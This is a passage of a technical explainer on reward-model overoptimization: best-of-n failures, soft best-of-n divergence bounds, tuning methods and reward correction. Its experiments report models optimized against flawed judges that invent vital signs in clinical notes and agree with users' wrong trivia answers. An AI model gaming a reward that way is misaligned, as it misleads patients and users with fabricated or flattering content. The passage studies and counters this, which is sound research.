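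More recent reward models do not always show a decline. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five kinds of task, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. The top-scored answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, and all six involved writing code. In one of these six, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, accuracy fell from the start and was between 7.6 and 17.1 points lower by n = 32.

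These tests cannot rule out failures at larger n. An error confined to the top fraction δ of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so a test with 32 candidates is very unlikely to detect an error in the top 0.1%. In a simulation with a mildly heavy-tailed error, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the base average.

### Soft best-of-n

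The softer version of best-of-n mentioned earlier, called soft best-of-n, picks one of its n draws with probability proportional to exp(βr). At β = 0 it samples from the base, and as β goes to infinity it becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n goes to infinity with β fixed, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* analyzes it for rewards converted to percentiles between 0 and 1. The divergence from the base is then at most

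log(n / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−β)]).

With n = 1,000, this is 2.0 nats at β = 2 and 6.9 nats at β = 10, where it is close to its upper limit of log n. A low β therefore limits the divergence no matter how many options the sampler draws.

The paper measures the proxy's quality by a "tilted error", (1/β) log E[exp(β(g − r)²)], with the average taken under the base. This soft maximum of the squared error equals the mean squared error at β = 0 and approaches the largest squared error as β goes to infinity. If the proxy is off by 1 on one output in a thousand and exact on the rest, the tilted error is 0.001 at β = 0, 0.03 at β = 5, 0.31 at β = 10 and 1 in the limit. When the proxy is poor, the paper's bound on the loss of true reward can be lower for soft best-of-n than for ordinary best-of-n.

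Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant with a single parameter, in which n is one plus a Poisson-distributed random number. For uniformly distributed rewards, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same expected reward.

### Choosing where to stop

If a designer can measure the true objective on a sample of outputs, the covariance identity shows where to stop lowering the temperature. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the β at which the covariance between true and proxy reward reaches zero. For soft best-of-n with a finite n, the relevant covariance is the one within each batch of n draws, averaged over batches.

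They tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that was exact except among its top-scored responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. At n = 50, a batch has a 92% chance of containing at least one response from the top 5%.

Gui and colleagues instead cap n. On half of the data, they compare the true reward of the four top-scored answers out of 32 with the overall average. If the top answers are worse, they choose a lower n on that half and test it on the other. For the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A soft best-of-n based on ranks did equally well, so the cap's main benefit is identifying which model and task are at risk. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted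 the failures almost as well as the top-four comparison.

Both methods need true labels. Gui and colleagues mention a 2026 alternative, Best-of-Tails, that does not. It estimates how heavy the tail of the proxy rewards is and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. But you cannot tell from the shape of the scores alone whether high-scoring answers are good. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a simple measure of the spread of top scores predicted failures less accurately than chance.

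### Repairing the reward before cooling

A designer can also correct the proxy and then optimize harder. The errors are hard to find because outputs from the base model rarely include the errors that a colder sampler will favor. Dandapanthula and colleagues address this with envelope sampling. They consider every reward close to the current proxy and, for each output, find the highest probability that any of these rewards would give it after optimization. They then rescale these probabilities to add to one and draw outputs for expert labeling from the resulting distribution. In practice, they draw from the model optimized against the current proxy and accept rare outputs more often than common ones.

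The loss from optimizing the corrected reward is provably at most β/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the remaining error. This bound grows with β, so a colder model needs a more accurate correction. The coverage factor is large if the labeled outputs leave out outputs that the optimized model might produce.

They tested the method in two settings:

- A small model wrote clinical notes from doctor–patient conversations, and an AI judge scored them for completeness, which rewarded invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes. When the notes came from the base model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. With notes from the envelope, it fell to 1.0%.
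- A model answered trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The model itself was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting towards the judge at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% with base samples but only 2.1% with envelope samples.

In the clinical test, a stronger AI model stood in for the physicians. Its quality ratings rose only from 0.651 to 0.658 with envelope sampling but fell to 0.563 with base samples, so the main benefit was avoiding that drop. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the proxy, which a designer usually cannot verify.

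*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* corrects a reward by combining it with other models. It treats each reward model as a distribution proportional to exp(r), then multiplies all the models' probabilities, each raised to its own power. Gradient ascent sets the powers using a few prompts whose true rewards are known, and an optional penalty keeps them finite. A power can be negative if a reward model is wrong more often than right. The paper tests this method on science questions with images, using a proxy reward built to reward some wrong answers, and on school mathematics with four language models. It reports better robustness with no loss of performance.

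The paper's theory shows why the models should make different mistakes. Suppose each model's log-odds for the correct answer to a yes-or-no question are Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. One model is right 84% of the time, and four independent models together are right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models are right only 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above 92%. The best powers in this example are infinite because the pooled score favors the correct answer more often than not, so cooling only removes the randomness of sampling.

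### When a learned reward is safe at zero temperature

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives conditions under which a learned reward quickly becomes good enough to use at temperature zero. Greedy methods optimize the current reward estimate without deliberately exploring uncertain options. Kang measures temperature-zero regret, the true reward lost by always choosing the response with the highest learned reward.

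If the training comparisons come from the base model, this regret shrinks exponentially with their number, so reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Learning the whole tilted distribution is slower, with a known guarantee of order 1/ε comparisons. If the model instead keeps collecting feedback as it improves, the total regret stays bounded however long this continues.

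The top choice is easier to learn because identifying it does not require exact scores. If the best response's true reward is at least Δ higher than every other response's, and every estimate is off by less than Δ/2, then the best response also has the highest learned reward, and choosing it gives zero regret. The probability of an error of Δ/2 or more shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

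Kang assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, which rules out errors that more data cannot fix. Kang also assumes that the same minimum lead Δ holds for every reward the model might learn, which rules out near-ties. The exponential rate can also be slow. In the three-option example, A appears in only about one in 500 comparisons drawn from the base, so there is a 1.8% chance that even 2,000 training comparisons never include it.
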